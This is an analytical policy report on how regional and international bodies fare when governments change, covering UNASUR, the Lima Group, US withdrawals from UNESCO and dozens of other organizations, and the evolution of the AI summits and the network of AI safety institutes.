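Most of these governments had already moved to a replacement. In March 2019 seven presidents and Guyana's ambassador met in Santiago to launch the Forum for the Progress of South America, or PROSUR, an informal coalition that left Venezuela out. World Politics Review's *South America Attempts to Unite, Again* (2019) said that the leaders "had come to bury Unasur". PROSUR's members could decide by majority vote, unlike UNASUR's.

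PROSUR did not replace what UNASUR had provided. When COVID-19 reached the region, UNASUR's health institute had stopped operating, and PROSUR had no group working on disease surveillance until May 2021. PROSUR was also just as vulnerable to elections. Chile, which had hosted the launch, suspended its participation in 2022 after the left-wing Gabriel Boric succeeded Sebastián Piñera as president.

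Three countries later returned to UNASUR under left-wing presidents: Argentina in April 2023, Brazil in May and Colombia in December. MercoPress' *Unasur* reports that Gustavo Petro had announced Colombia's return that May, when Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, brought 11 South American presidents together in Brasília.

UNASUR did not resume its work. It has had no secretary-general since January 2017 and no rotating president since April 2019, though eight of the twelve countries are still formally members in 2026, including Peru, whose participation remains suspended. Conservatives now govern several of the countries that would have to revive it, including Argentina and Chile. Even Lula, with a fourth term ahead of him, planned to present his ideas on regional integration at a summit of Mercosur, a South American trade bloc, according to Gazeta News' *Brasil quer aproximar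 Mercosul de mercados do Caribe e América Central* (2026).

### The Lima Group

In July 2017, Venezuela's government held an election for a new assembly that would displace the opposition-controlled National Assembly. The Organization of American States lacked the votes to invoke its democratic charter in response. Nine days after the election, representatives of 11 Latin American countries and Canada met in Lima and declared that they would not recognize the new assembly. UNASUR could not have acted so quickly, because it had no secretary-general and its members disagreed about Venezuela.

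The Lima Group had no written rules of its own. Foreign ministers ran it and decided each time where to meet. It had no legal power to impose sanctions, so each member had to act under its own laws. At first the group called for negotiations between Venezuela's government and the opposition. In January 2019 most members recognized the opposition leader Juan Guaidó as president, and the group began to favour sanctions and the removal of Nicolás Maduro.

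Mexico was the first Lima Group member to break with the others. Andrés Manuel López Obrador took office in December 2018, and a month later Mexico refused to join them in rejecting Maduro's new term. Barros and Gonçalves date Mexico's formal exit to 2020, while other accounts give 2021. Bolivia joined under Jeanine Áñez, who took power after Evo Morales resigned in 2019, and left as soon as Luis Arce replaced her. Argentina left in March 2021, and Saint Lucia left that August, within weeks of an election there.

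Peru, the Lima Group's founding host, announced in August 2021 under Pedro Castillo's government that it would withdraw. The foreign minister resigned that month, his successor supported the group, and Peru never formally left. The group gradually became inactive around that time without declaring an end.

Elections only partly explain the Lima Group's decline. Recognizing Guaidó did not remove Maduro, so even governments that still opposed Maduro had less reason to keep meeting. A group formed to deal with one crisis may also end sooner than one with a continuing task, whatever its legal form.

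### Elections and exits compared

| Arrangement | Country | New leader | Election | What the government did | Months in office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNASUR | Colombia | Duque | June 2018 | Gave notice, August 2018 | under 1 |
| UNASUR | Ecuador | Moreno | April 2017 | Announced exit, March 2019 | 22 |
| UNASUR | Argentina | Macri | November 2015 | Left, April 2019 | 40 |
| UNASUR | Brazil | Bolsonaro | October 2018 | Left, April 2019 | 3 |
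| UNASUR | Chile | Piñera | December 2017 | Left, April 2019 | 13 |
| UNASUR | Paraguay | Abdo | April 2018 | Left, April 2019 | 8 |
| UNASUR | Uruguay | Lacalle Pou | November 2019 | Announced exit, March 2020 | under 1 |
| UNASUR | Argentina | Fernández | October 2019 | Returned, April 2023 | 40 |
| UNASUR | Brazil | Lula | October 2022 | Returned, May 2023 | 4 |
| UNASUR | Colombia | Petro | June 2022 | Returned, December 2023 | 16 |
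| Lima Group | Mexico | López Obrador | July 2018 | Broke with the group's position, January 2019 | 1 |
| Lima Group | Bolivia | Arce | October 2020 | Left, November 2020 | under 1 |
| Lima Group | Argentina | Fernández | October 2019 | Left, March 2021 | 15 |
| Lima Group | Saint Lucia | Pierre | July 2021 | Left, August 2021 | under 1 |
| Lima Group | Peru | Castillo | June 2021 | Announced exit, August 2021, then dropped it | under 1 |

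Every country holds elections every few years, so any exit will follow some election. Exits soon after a term begins are better evidence that elections mattered. The first month is about 2% of a four-year term, so exits unrelated to elections would rarely fall in it, but two of the seven withdrawals from UNASUR did.

Four of the other withdrawals came in April 2019, although the presidents responsible had been in office for between three and 40 months. PROSUR had started a few weeks earlier, so these governments were probably acting together. In two of the seven withdrawals, the presidency had not changed party. Abdo belonged to the same party as his predecessor, and Moreno had won as the candidate of his predecessor's party before turning against his predecessor.

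### What the treaty changed

In practice, members of both UNASUR and the Lima Group could stop cooperating at once, and UNASUR's treaty did little to slow a government that had decided to leave. Colombia's withdrawal from UNASUR took effect in February 2019, after its notice period, but it had stopped taking part and paying in April 2018. Mexico likewise stopped supporting the Lima Group's joint positions well before it formally left.

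Legislatures made more difference. The CEPR study reports that Bolivia's lower house rejected a bill to leave UNASUR in 2019, and that a similar bill in Peru never reached a full vote. Both countries remained members. Chile's lower house also opposed leaving, but its vote was not binding and Piñera withdrew anyway. According to Barros and Gonçalves, the legislatures of Argentina, Brazil, Colombia and Paraguay never debated the withdrawal. Legislators could not make the government take part even where they prevented an exit, and Peru's suspension continued.

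The treaty mattered most when governments wanted to return. Because it remained in force for the countries that had not left, Argentina, Brazil and Colombia could rejoin without negotiating a new treaty or waiting for nine ratifications, which had taken almost three years the first time. The rules for the councils and the secretariat were also still in place. The Lima Group had no membership procedure, so rejoining it would have been even easier, but by then it no longer existed.

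But a legal framework alone does not make a working organization. Before Brazil and Argentina returned in 2023, the CEPR study by the former Ecuadorian foreign minister Guillaume Long argued that members could relaunch UNASUR because the treaty was still valid. A critic in Latinoamérica21's *UNASUR* called the study "very legalistic". Events since then support the critic. The two countries had supplied more than half the budget, but even after they returned, the members did not appoint a secretary-general.

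### Ideology, the consensus rule and Venezuela

Many of the governments that left UNASUR said it had become a tool of the left. The opinion piece *UNASUR, el sueño que no fue* (Minuto30, January 2026) blames leaders who could not separate regional cooperation from political activism. Countries tended to leave under conservative governments and return under left-wing ones, which seems to support this.

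But some leaders do not fit the pattern. Chile ratified the treaty in November 2010, during Piñera's first term, and Piñera also took Chile out in 2019. Juan Manuel Santos became president of Colombia in 2010, before it ratified the treaty, and was still president when it joined the suspension of April 2018. On the left, Boric did not bring Chile back in his four years as president. Conservatives could evidently work within UNASUR in its early years, so something else must have changed.

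The consensus rule is a more specific explanation. The CEPR study argues that the rule gave each member a veto at every level and contributed greatly to the paralysis. With majority voting, Venezuela and Bolivia could not have kept the secretary-general's post empty by themselves. But only six of the twelve member governments are known to have supported Bordón, so he would have needed at least one more vote. Majority voting might also have driven out the governments that lost, since Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild found that governments are more likely to leave organizations that can outvote them.

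Mercosur's members also have to act by common agreement, according to Exame's *Argentina assume presidência rotativa do Mercosul; entenda como funciona mecanismo* (2026), but Mercosur has kept working. Brazil has withdrawn its ambassador from Argentina after personal insults from Argentina's president, Javier Milei, yet Brazilian diplomats say that Mercosur still functions. They have an interest in saying so, but Mercosur's trade agreement with the European Union did take provisional effect in May 2026, according to América TeVé's *Uruguay asume la presidencia del Mercosur con el desafío de hacerlo*. PROSUR, by contrast, allowed majority votes and still achieved little.

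Barros and Gonçalves put more weight on the crisis in Venezuela and its neighbours' responses, which explain the timing better than ideology does. In March 2018 Piñera still wanted to apply UNASUR's democracy rules to Venezuela, and he helped to replace the organization only later. The crisis may also explain why the change of presidents in 2022 and 2023 did not revive UNASUR. At the Brasília meeting in 2023, the left-wing Boric and Uruguay's conservative president, Luis Lacalle Pou, both criticized Lula's defence of Maduro.

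The causes probably worked together. Venezuela's crisis divided the members, who then could not choose a leader because the decision required consensus. By the time new presidents considered leaving, UNASUR was doing so little that they had little to lose. Mercosur had suspended Venezuela in 2016, so the same conflict could not block its decisions. An AI body that includes rival powers could reduce the risk of being left without a leader by having a deputy take over automatically when members cannot agree on a new head, though this would not stop them from withholding money.

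Unlike UNASUR, Mercosur also has companies that would lose money if it collapsed. Its members traded $51 billion with one another in 2025. Barros and Gonçalves cite an argument from research on Brexit that economic ties make it harder for a government to leave a regional organization, and UNASUR created few such ties. By the same logic, a new government would find it harder to abandon an AI body if companies relied on its safety certificates to sell their models abroad.

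## UNESCO and the United States withdrawals from international organizations

UNASUR stopped working after countries that supplied more than half of its budget stopped paying. The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization (UNESCO), a treaty body dating from 1945, has twice gone long periods without money from its largest contributor, the United States, and still operates. The United States is due to leave UNESCO again at the end of December 2026. In January 2026, President Trump also ordered US withdrawal from 66 other bodies, some based on treaties and some not.

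### Three departures and two returns

TRT World's *US exits UNESCO over Palestine membership, marking third withdrawal in history* and Euronews summarize the reasons successive administrations gave for leaving or returning.

| Year | President | What the United States did | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Reagan | Left | Politicized programmes and mismanagement |
| 2003 | George W. Bush | Returned | UNESCO had reformed |
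| 2011 | Obama | Stopped paying but stayed a member | US law, after UNESCO admitted Palestine |
| 2018 | Trump | Left | Bias against Israel, unpaid dues, lack of reform |
| 2023 | Biden | Returned | China's growing influence in UNESCO |
| 2026 | Trump | Due to leave | Palestine's membership, "divisive" social causes, the UN's development goals |

Changes of the party in the White House explain the last three moves better than the first three. Trump gave notice about nine months into his first term, Biden reversed that withdrawal, and Trump gave notice again six months into his second term. But Reagan had been president for almost three years when he gave notice in December 1983, and the country did not rejoin during the eight years that Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was president. It returned under George W. Bush, another Republican.

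US funding for UNESCO stopped in 2011 because of a law, not an election. The law bars funding for UN bodies that admit Palestine as a full member, as NE Global explains, and it applied even though the Obama administration wanted to keep paying. The United States lost its vote in 2013 because of the unpaid dues. Congress has made it harder for a president to leave NATO, but in this case its restrictions prevented a president from funding UNESCO.

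Under UNESCO's constitution, a withdrawal takes effect on 31 December of the year after the member gives notice. The notice period therefore lasts between one and two years, and was about 17 months for the notice of July 2025. The presidency did not change hands during any of the three American notice periods. In *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas mention two withdrawals that a notice period did stop. Trump gave notice to the World Health Organization in 2020, and Biden cancelled it after taking office. The Universal Postal Union kept the United States as a member by changing its rules during the notice period. A notice period seems to protect an organization mainly when a president gives notice late in a term, or when the complaint is narrow enough to settle.

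### How UNESCO adjusted to the lost money

UNESCO's regular budget comes from its members' assessed contributions. The United States and Israel both stopped paying theirs in 2011, which removed about 22% of that budget. According to *Review of management and administration* (Goitsemang, 2026), a report for the UN's Joint Inspection Unit, UNESCO was about $75 million short that year and had to cut about $188 million, or 29%, in 2012 and 2013. The cut was probably larger than the American share because UNESCO also had to make up the 2011 shortfall. It reduced its staff and postponed or cancelled some activities.

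The formal exit in 2018 cost UNESCO much less, since the United States had not paid its dues for seven years. The approved regular budget fell from $667 million in 2016–2017 to $535 million in 2020–2021, but this mostly brought it closer to what UNESCO was receiving.

UNESCO replaced the money by raising more from other governments and private donors. Voluntary contributions grew from $392 million in 2016–2017 to $1.09 billion in 2024–2025. When the United States announced its latest exit, Audrey Azoulay, then UNESCO's director-general, said the organization was ready and that the United States now supplied only 8% of its budget, according to UN News' *UN laments US withdrawal from its educational and cultural agency* (2025).

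The United States still owes 22% of UNESCO's regular budget, or about $151 million of the $685 million for 2024–2025. That is 8% of UNESCO's total income of about $1.89 billion, but this percentage understates the loss because donors tightly earmark around 85% of the voluntary money for particular projects. UNESCO cannot freely use a grant for schools in one country to pay its auditors or keep an office open in another.

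Goitsemang found that this dependence on earmarked money had changed how UNESCO works. Donors' wishes had increasingly displaced the priorities members had agreed on together, and nearly half the personnel were consultants or worked under service contracts. Managers acknowledged that project money was paying for staff and statutory work that the regular budget should cover. He warned that UNESCO could become a "project factory", but noted that other UN agencies face the same risk.

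The American absence also gave China more influence. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) reports that China had become the largest contributor to the regular budget by 2020. It argues that China can now take the lead in UNESCO on standards for the use of AI in education, and that these may differ from what many Western governments want. An organization that survives a sponsor's exit may therefore pursue different aims afterwards.

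Goitsemang expects the 2026 exit to destabilize UNESCO's budget and affect programmes that depended on American support. Azoulay also expected "inevitably reduced resources", according to The National (2025), but her statement on the withdrawal said UNESCO was not considering layoffs at that stage. At a board meeting in October 2025, several governments, including Britain, supported a budget with no increase for inflation, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025). UNESCO has kept working, and on 19 October 2026 the board extended its emergency programme for Ukraine, according to iPress, a Ukrainian news site.

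### The order of January 2026

On 7 January 2026, Trump signed the order to leave the 66 bodies. The official list, in the Federal Register's *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), contains 35 non-UN bodies and 31 UN bodies. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) gives the same numbers. UNESCO is not on the list because the United States had already given notice that it would leave.

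The number 66 overstates how many memberships the United States is ending, because several of the UN entries are bodies that countries cannot join, such as a department of the UN secretariat, a staff college and a group that coordinates UN agencies' work on water. For the UN entries, the order defines withdrawal as ending participation or funding as far as the law permits. Some of the other entries, such as the International Union for Conservation of Nature, have both governments and private groups as members.

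The rest of the list includes all three forms of arrangement.

| Form | Examples from the list | How a government leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty body | International Renewable Energy Agency, International Tropical Timber Organization, UN Framework Convention on Climate Change | Usually gives formal notice |
| Informal coalition | Freedom Online Coalition, Global Counterterrorism Forum, Partnership for Atlantic Cooperation | Stops attending |
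| Hosted body | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | Stops attending and paying |

The Senate approved the climate convention in 1992, and the convention requires a year's notice of withdrawal. The Partnership for Atlantic Cooperation had no treaty. The Biden administration launched it in 2023, and the United States, its sponsor, left little more than two years later. The Freedom Online Coalition and the Global Counterterrorism Forum both began in 2011, under Obama, and the United States stayed in them throughout Trump's first term.

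The United States seems to have chosen which bodies to leave more by their subject than by their legal form. The climate bodies on the list range from a voluntary energy compact to a treaty, the UN climate convention, according to the Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *White House and State Department Announce Withdrawals from International Organizations*. The list omits security arrangements that the administration values, whether they have a treaty, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or not, like the Proliferation Security Initiative.

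It is too early to say how many of these bodies will close. At least one on the list, the International Law Commission, is still working on its definition of non-binding agreements. Some of the UN bodies on the list are shrinking, but the order did not start this. The UN's core budget for 2026, which pays for several of them, came with plans to cut 19% of jobs, according to Varghese in *United Nations braces for 19% job cuts after shrinking 2026 budget*. Governments had approved that budget before Trump signed the order. Verfassungsblog's *Retreating from Internationalism* (2026) says the United States had already been disengaging from some of the bodies, which makes the effect of leaving them harder to measure. The ten-year rule for inactive groups will also delay any count of deaths among the informal coalitions.

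### How often organizations die after a member leaves

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, studied 532 treaty bodies between 1909 and 2014. They counted a body as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat, but not if another organization replaced or absorbed it. By this definition, 136 died, an average of about 0.7% a year. Other data suggest a similar rate, 0.6% a year, for young treaty bodies that end without a successor.

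Only 7% of the international organizations that ceased to exist had ever had a member withdraw, and about 13% of withdrawals were followed at any later time by the end of the organization. In 40% of cases, the country that left later rejoined.

The study used Cox models to compare an organization's risk of death in the year after a member announced its exit with the risk in other years. The models adjust for features such as the organization's size, region and subject. Their coefficients convert into the following relative risks.

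| Who left | Risk of death compared with no such exit | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Any member | 1.6 times | 0.4 to 6 times |
| Each additional member | 1.3 times | 0.7 to 2.5 times |
| A founding member | 5.3 times | 1.4 to 20 times |
| An economically powerful member | Almost zero | Not meaningful |

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that member exits, whether one or several, do not generally lead to the death of an international organization. They also conclude that a founder's exit does raise the risk, while a powerful member's exit is associated with survival. A member counted as powerful if its economy was among the three largest in the organization or in the top fifth.

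The first of these conclusions is weaker than it sounds because the study treats the lack of a statistically significant effect as evidence of no effect, even though the margin of error includes a sixfold increase. Their earlier working paper, which covered 1815 to 2014, found that the risk rose when a larger share of members left. The published version does not find this, so the result appears to depend on choices about the data and the model.

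The finding about powerful members needs even more caution. A risk of almost zero usually means that no body in the data died in the year after a powerful member left. The study covers 100 of these exits, and if each body had a 0.7% chance of dying the following year, there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths. The result is therefore what one would expect if these exits made no difference, and it does not show that they help. By the same arithmetic, the fivefold risk after a founder leaves probably rests on two or three deaths. The study also checked effects over longer periods and found mostly similar results.

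The simple counts are more convincing. Of 51 organizations that lost an economically powerful member, 44 survived and five died. The United States left 12 organizations between 1919 and 2011, none of which died, and later rejoined six. The study also found that organizations were more likely to survive if the country that left came back. This finding is partly circular, because a country can only return to an organization that still exists.

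No country in this history had previously left so many bodies at once. All governments together announced just over 400 withdrawals between 1913 and 2022. Donors that might have rescued one organization in the past may now have to choose among dozens.

### Why some abandoned organizations decay

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether institutions need a dominant power. According to the theory of hegemonic stability, they do, because such a state pays more than its share and can use rewards or pressure to make others keep their commitments. Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that cooperation can continue without one if the other members' interests are close enough. Snidal showed in a formal model that the remaining states may even be better off. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas draw on both sides of this debate and list what an institution may lose when a powerful member leaves: money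 and expertise, the member's weight in the market, and leadership.

Money appears to be the easiest of these to replace. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in the 1990s. It cut staff and reorganized, which persuaded Britain and Germany to stay. Denmark and Switzerland pledged substantial extra contributions. The United States did not return, but the organization survived. An exit can also remove a source of conflict. Several UN agencies were in dispute with apartheid South Africa before it left, and the remaining members could then get on with their work.

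A departing member's market share is much harder to replace than its dues. Governments founded the International Bauxite Association in 1974 to represent countries that produce bauxite, the ore used to make aluminium. Australia, which mined about 30% of the world's supply, announced its departure in 1991, and the members later dissolved the association. Other donors could have covered Australia's dues, but they could not have given the association influence over Australia's mines. Several other important members had also left, and governments were turning away from managing commodity prices at the time, which contributed to the dissolution.

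An organization in this position can also survive but lose control of what it was supposed to regulate. Japan left the International Whaling Commission in 2019 after trying for years to lift the commission's ban on commercial whaling. The commission still exists, and its remaining members agree more than before, but the ban no longer applies to Japan, one of the few countries that wanted to hunt whales commercially.

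### The indispensable member

UNESCO could keep working without the United States because most of its work happens elsewhere. It can train teachers in Senegal or help protect a temple in Cambodia whether or not the United States pays its dues. The United States mainly contributed money, and UNESCO found other donors, although their money came with more conditions.

A body that oversees frontier AI would depend on the United States in a different way, because most of the leading developers are there. If the United States left, other governments could pay for the secretariat and hire experts, but they could not order an American company to show inspectors an unreleased model, just as the bauxite association could not direct Australian mines. The body might well survive, as other organizations have after the United States left, but their record is weak evidence of whether it could still do its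 work.

The remaining members would have some power if their markets were large enough, because they could require companies to pass safety tests before selling a model there. A company that wanted those customers would have a reason to cooperate even if its own government had left. But the requirement would not cover models that a developer used only inside its own laboratories, and a company could respond to a strict test by releasing the model elsewhere first.

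## The AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

The United States and Britain were the main sponsors of two informal arrangements on frontier AI when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden as president in January 2025, six months after Labour defeated the Conservatives in a British election. One is a series of summits, which Britain began at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The other is a network of government institutes that study and test AI models, which ten members launched in San Francisco a year later. Neither has a treaty or a secretariat. Both have continued, but the summits have dropped most of what governments promised about frontier AI at the first two meetings, and the network has removed the word "safety" from its name.

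### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's Conservative prime minister, hosted the first summit. All 28 countries that attended, including the United States and China, signed its declaration, as did the European Union. The signatories agreed that deliberate misuse of frontier models, or losing control of them, could create substantial risks, and they promised policies based on those risks. Around the same time, Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute, a government office that tests models and studies their dangers.

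Britain and South Korea co-hosted the second summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks, which describe how a developer will measure severe risks and what it will do about them. Twenty-seven countries and the European Union agreed to work on thresholds for severe risk. China took part in the summit but did not sign this agreement. A threshold might specify, for example, how much help a model could give someone making a biological weapon before its developer had to add safeguards. According to Transformer's *Leaked*, governments hoped to develop proposals in time for the next summit, in France.

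France called the third meeting, in February 2025, the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron hosted it with India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, and participants came from more than 100 countries. The summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) gives priority to wider access to AI, competition between suppliers, the future of work and the environment. It calls for safe and trustworthy AI, but it only notes the voluntary commitments from the earlier summits and contains no thresholds for severe risk.

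The Brussels Times' *58 countries, excluding the United States, agree on open, ethical AI* (2025) counts 58 countries as signatories, while Europe 1's *61 pays, sans les États-Unis, s'accorde pour une IA «ouverte»* counts 61. The higher count probably includes three organizations. In the numbered list in the Élysée's *AI Action Summit Declaration*, the Vatican is 58th, followed by UNESCO, the United Nations and the European Commission.

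The United States and Britain both declined to sign the summit declaration. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry as it was taking off. A British spokesperson made nearly the opposite complaint, that the declaration "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" (quoted in Olson, *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*).

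India hosted the fourth meeting, the AI Impact Summit, in February 2026. More than 80 countries, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed its declaration, but the declaration's measures were voluntary and it set no thresholds for severe risk. Several developers of frontier models promised to share aggregate data on how people use AI and to improve their tests in more languages.

| Summit | Main promise on frontier AI | United States | China | United Kingdom |
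|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 1–2 November 2023 | Policies based on risks such as misuse and loss of control | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 21–22 May 2024 | Thresholds for severe risk; company safety frameworks | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 10–11 February 2025 | Nothing specific | Did not sign | Signed | Did not sign |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Usage data and tests in more languages, from companies | Signed | Signed | Signed |

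Only two of the summits produced a declaration that both the United States and China signed. The first was Bletchley Park, held before anyone had proposed detailed commitments, and the second was New Delhi, where the declaration avoided them.

### Why the agenda changed

The change of president explains the American refusal in Paris much better than it explains the new agenda. Trump had been in office for three weeks, and Vance's objection to regulation matched his administration's policy. But the draft that Transformer obtained was dated 30 January, ten days after the inauguration, and already barely mentioned the risks of AI. French officials had been preparing the summit for months, led by Anne Bouverot, who had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction".

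The work on thresholds seems to have lapsed because the summit had a new host, France, with other priorities. The lapse did not follow a change of French president, since Macron had been in office since 2017 and his government had signed the Bletchley Declaration.

Britain's refusal is harder to interpret. The Labour government, then seven months in office, said it wanted more clarity on governance. It may also have wanted to avoid a public disagreement with the United States. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the British institute, told Transformer before the summit that Britain should strongly consider refusing if the United States did.

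The Nuclear Security Summits kept the same goals for six years, and the United States hosted the first and last. Hosts of the AI summits have had more freedom to choose the subjects and guests, and no government has been responsible for following up on earlier promises. Companies made more progress on their safety frameworks than governments did on their thresholds. Several developers published frameworks around the time of the Paris summit, which they could do without waiting for dozens of governments to agree.

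*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warned before the Paris meeting that the summits relied heavily on each host's ability to organize a complex event quickly, and that later hosts might lack the early hosts' expertise in AI safety. It also credited the regular schedule with turning early discussions into firm commitments, since governments in Seoul could ask companies to present their frameworks at the next summit.

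### The next summit

Countries volunteer to host the summits, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. According to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss government prepared its offer with India, secured the money and announced in January 2026 that it was willing to host, but left the final decision to the New Delhi summit. President Guy Parmelin confirmed the plan there, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028.

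The theme of the Geneva summit is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). *Geneva AI Summit 2027*, a web page by the Swiss communications office BAKOM, lists two priorities: AI as a source of prosperity, and its trustworthy, safe use. Frontier AI could fit under the second, but neither priority requires the summit to discuss it.

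The 2027 AI summit in Geneva will not include a meeting of heads of state and government, to save money. Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* puts the budget at about six million francs and says the government also wants private companies to contribute. A cheaper meeting is easier for a later host to repeat, but leaders who do not attend do not have to answer for their earlier promises in front of one another.

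The summits are also becoming less frequent. About six months passed between the first two, another nine months before Paris, and another twelve before New Delhi. The Geneva summit will follow sixteen months after that, long enough for developers to release several generations of frontier models.

Albert Rösti, the Swiss minister responsible for the 2027 Geneva summit, wants it to establish stable processes for international dialogue, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). There is demand for such processes. In its *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026), the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace found clear frustration among stakeholders with summits that produce principles but do not put them into practice.

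### Proposals for a standing structure

Velasco and colleagues propose a structure that would make the summit series less dependent on its host. Their memo's 30 contributors include Duncan Snidal, who helped compile the dataset of informal groups, and Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the international scientific report on AI safety that began at Bletchley Park. Not all the contributors agree with every recommendation.

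Their main proposal is to divide each summit into two tracks. In the first, a core group would discuss only the governance of the most advanced AI. Governments could qualify through their AI capabilities, their legal authority over leading developers, their concentration of experts or their regulation. The leading companies would take part too, as observers if only countries can be members. In the second, a wider set of countries would discuss how AI can serve the public, and the host would set the agenda.

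The core group would choose hosts by voting on bids two years in advance, rotating the role between regions where possible. The previous, current and next hosts would work together on a multi-year plan, and a small permanent team would work across summits. Between the annual summits, ministers and technical experts would meet to check progress on earlier promises.

Velasco and colleagues considered a fully independent secretariat within an existing international organization but preferred a small team that could grow later. Their caution fits the record of other informal groups. Most of those that gained both a treaty and a secretariat took more than a decade to do so, and others have never gained both.

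With two tracks, France could have added jobs and energy to the Paris summit's agenda without displacing the work on thresholds, because the core group would have controlled that part. But hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces, so a host with little interest in severe risks could still leave the core group's conclusions out of the declaration. To be useful, the core group would also have to include the United States and probably China, and either could hold up its agenda.

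Governments have so far adopted the easier parts of this design. They announced the 2028 host more than two years ahead, and Switzerland has worked with the previous and next hosts. They do not seem to have created the permanent team or the separate track on advanced AI, both of which would do more to preserve earlier promises.

### A network launched between two presidents

The network of institutes began with a statement of intent at the Seoul summit. Some members were already cooperating in pairs. The Government of Canada's *Joint ministerial statement between Canada and the UK* records an agreement on AI safety with Michelle Donelan, the Conservative technology minister. Labour kept the British institute after winning the July 2024 election, and the institute continued to help build the network.

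The network launched on 21 November 2024, 16 days after Trump won the US election and 60 days before he took office. Its members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, which became the first chair. China was not a member.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) sets four priorities: research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI, common practices for testing models, shared approaches to interpreting the tests, and the inclusion of countries at all levels of development. Its commitments are weak. The work "may" include joint tests and the exchange of results, "as appropriate", so a member could withhold every result without breaking a promise.

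The timing may explain some of this caution. The American officials in San Francisco could not know what the next administration would support, and a modest technical mission gave it little to reject. By launching before the inauguration, they also left Trump with a working network that he would have to decide to abandon, whereas an unfinished plan could have lapsed without a decision. They could not protect the American institute in the same way, because the Commerce Department had created it without a specific law and a new secretary could change its name and purpose without asking Congress.

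### Three new names

Britain was the first to rename its institute, which became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The Labour government said the institute would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech.

In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center continued to arrange voluntary tests with companies and to study risks to national security. It also took on the task of opposing foreign rules it considered burdensome for American companies.

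The network also changed its name in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego alongside a large AI research conference. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It lists the same ten members, including the United States.

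The change of coordinator may matter more than the new name. The United States led the network at its launch, but a year later a more willing government had taken over the organizing work. This makes the network less dependent on American leadership, but it does not replace American influence over the companies.

### Joint tests and guidance

The institutes had finished their first joint test by the San Francisco launch. Several ran the same kinds of tests on one of Meta's Llama models to find out why different teams get different results. In 2025 members ran two more exercises, one on how models perform in different languages and the other on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The published account of the agent exercise lists nine of the ten members as participants, all except the United States.

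Such exercises matter because governments need comparable tests before they can agree on anything stricter. If the British and Japanese institutes tested the same model and got different scores, their governments could not agree on whether it had crossed a threshold for severe risk.

The network completed its first guidance document in mid-2026, around the time of a meeting in Seoul. The British AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes the document as advice for independent evaluators. The guidance covers how to define a test's purpose, choose suitable benchmarks, keep settings and scoring consistent, record results, and find errors. It also covers capability elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can, because a careless test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

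Individual institutes published advice on related problems. Singapore's institute wrote about testing complete AI systems as well as the models inside them, and France's wrote about which tests to run when time and computing power are short. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should explain their aims and methods openly but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or bypass a model's safeguards. The network will give particular attention to agents in its next guidance.

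The summits and the network score differently on the three measures of durability.

| Measure | Summit series | Network of institutes |
|---|---|---|
| Still exists | Yes, with hosts lined up until 2028 | Yes, with all ten founding members |
| Still active | Yes, but at growing intervals | Yes, with meetings, joint tests and new guidance |
| Still does its founding work | Mostly not, since the work on thresholds lapsed | Partly, in shared methods more than in shared results |

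The network scores better than the summit series on its founding work, partly because its members promised so little. It has done much of what its mission statement describes, but the statement never required anyone to warn other governments about a dangerous model. The summit series had set itself a more demanding task.

### Loss of purpose or adaptation

Critics can read the network's new name as a loss of purpose. MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025). The 2024 mission statement refers to AI safety more than a dozen times and describes the institutes' aim as reducing harm. In the British announcement of December 2025, the word "safety" appears only in the old name, and the minister justifies the work as a way to build trust in AI so that more people will use it.

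The guidance document partly supports this reading, because its advice would be as useful to a bank choosing a chatbot as to a government looking for dangerous capabilities. A broader mission would also allow members to gradually stop studying severe risks without clearly breaking a promise.

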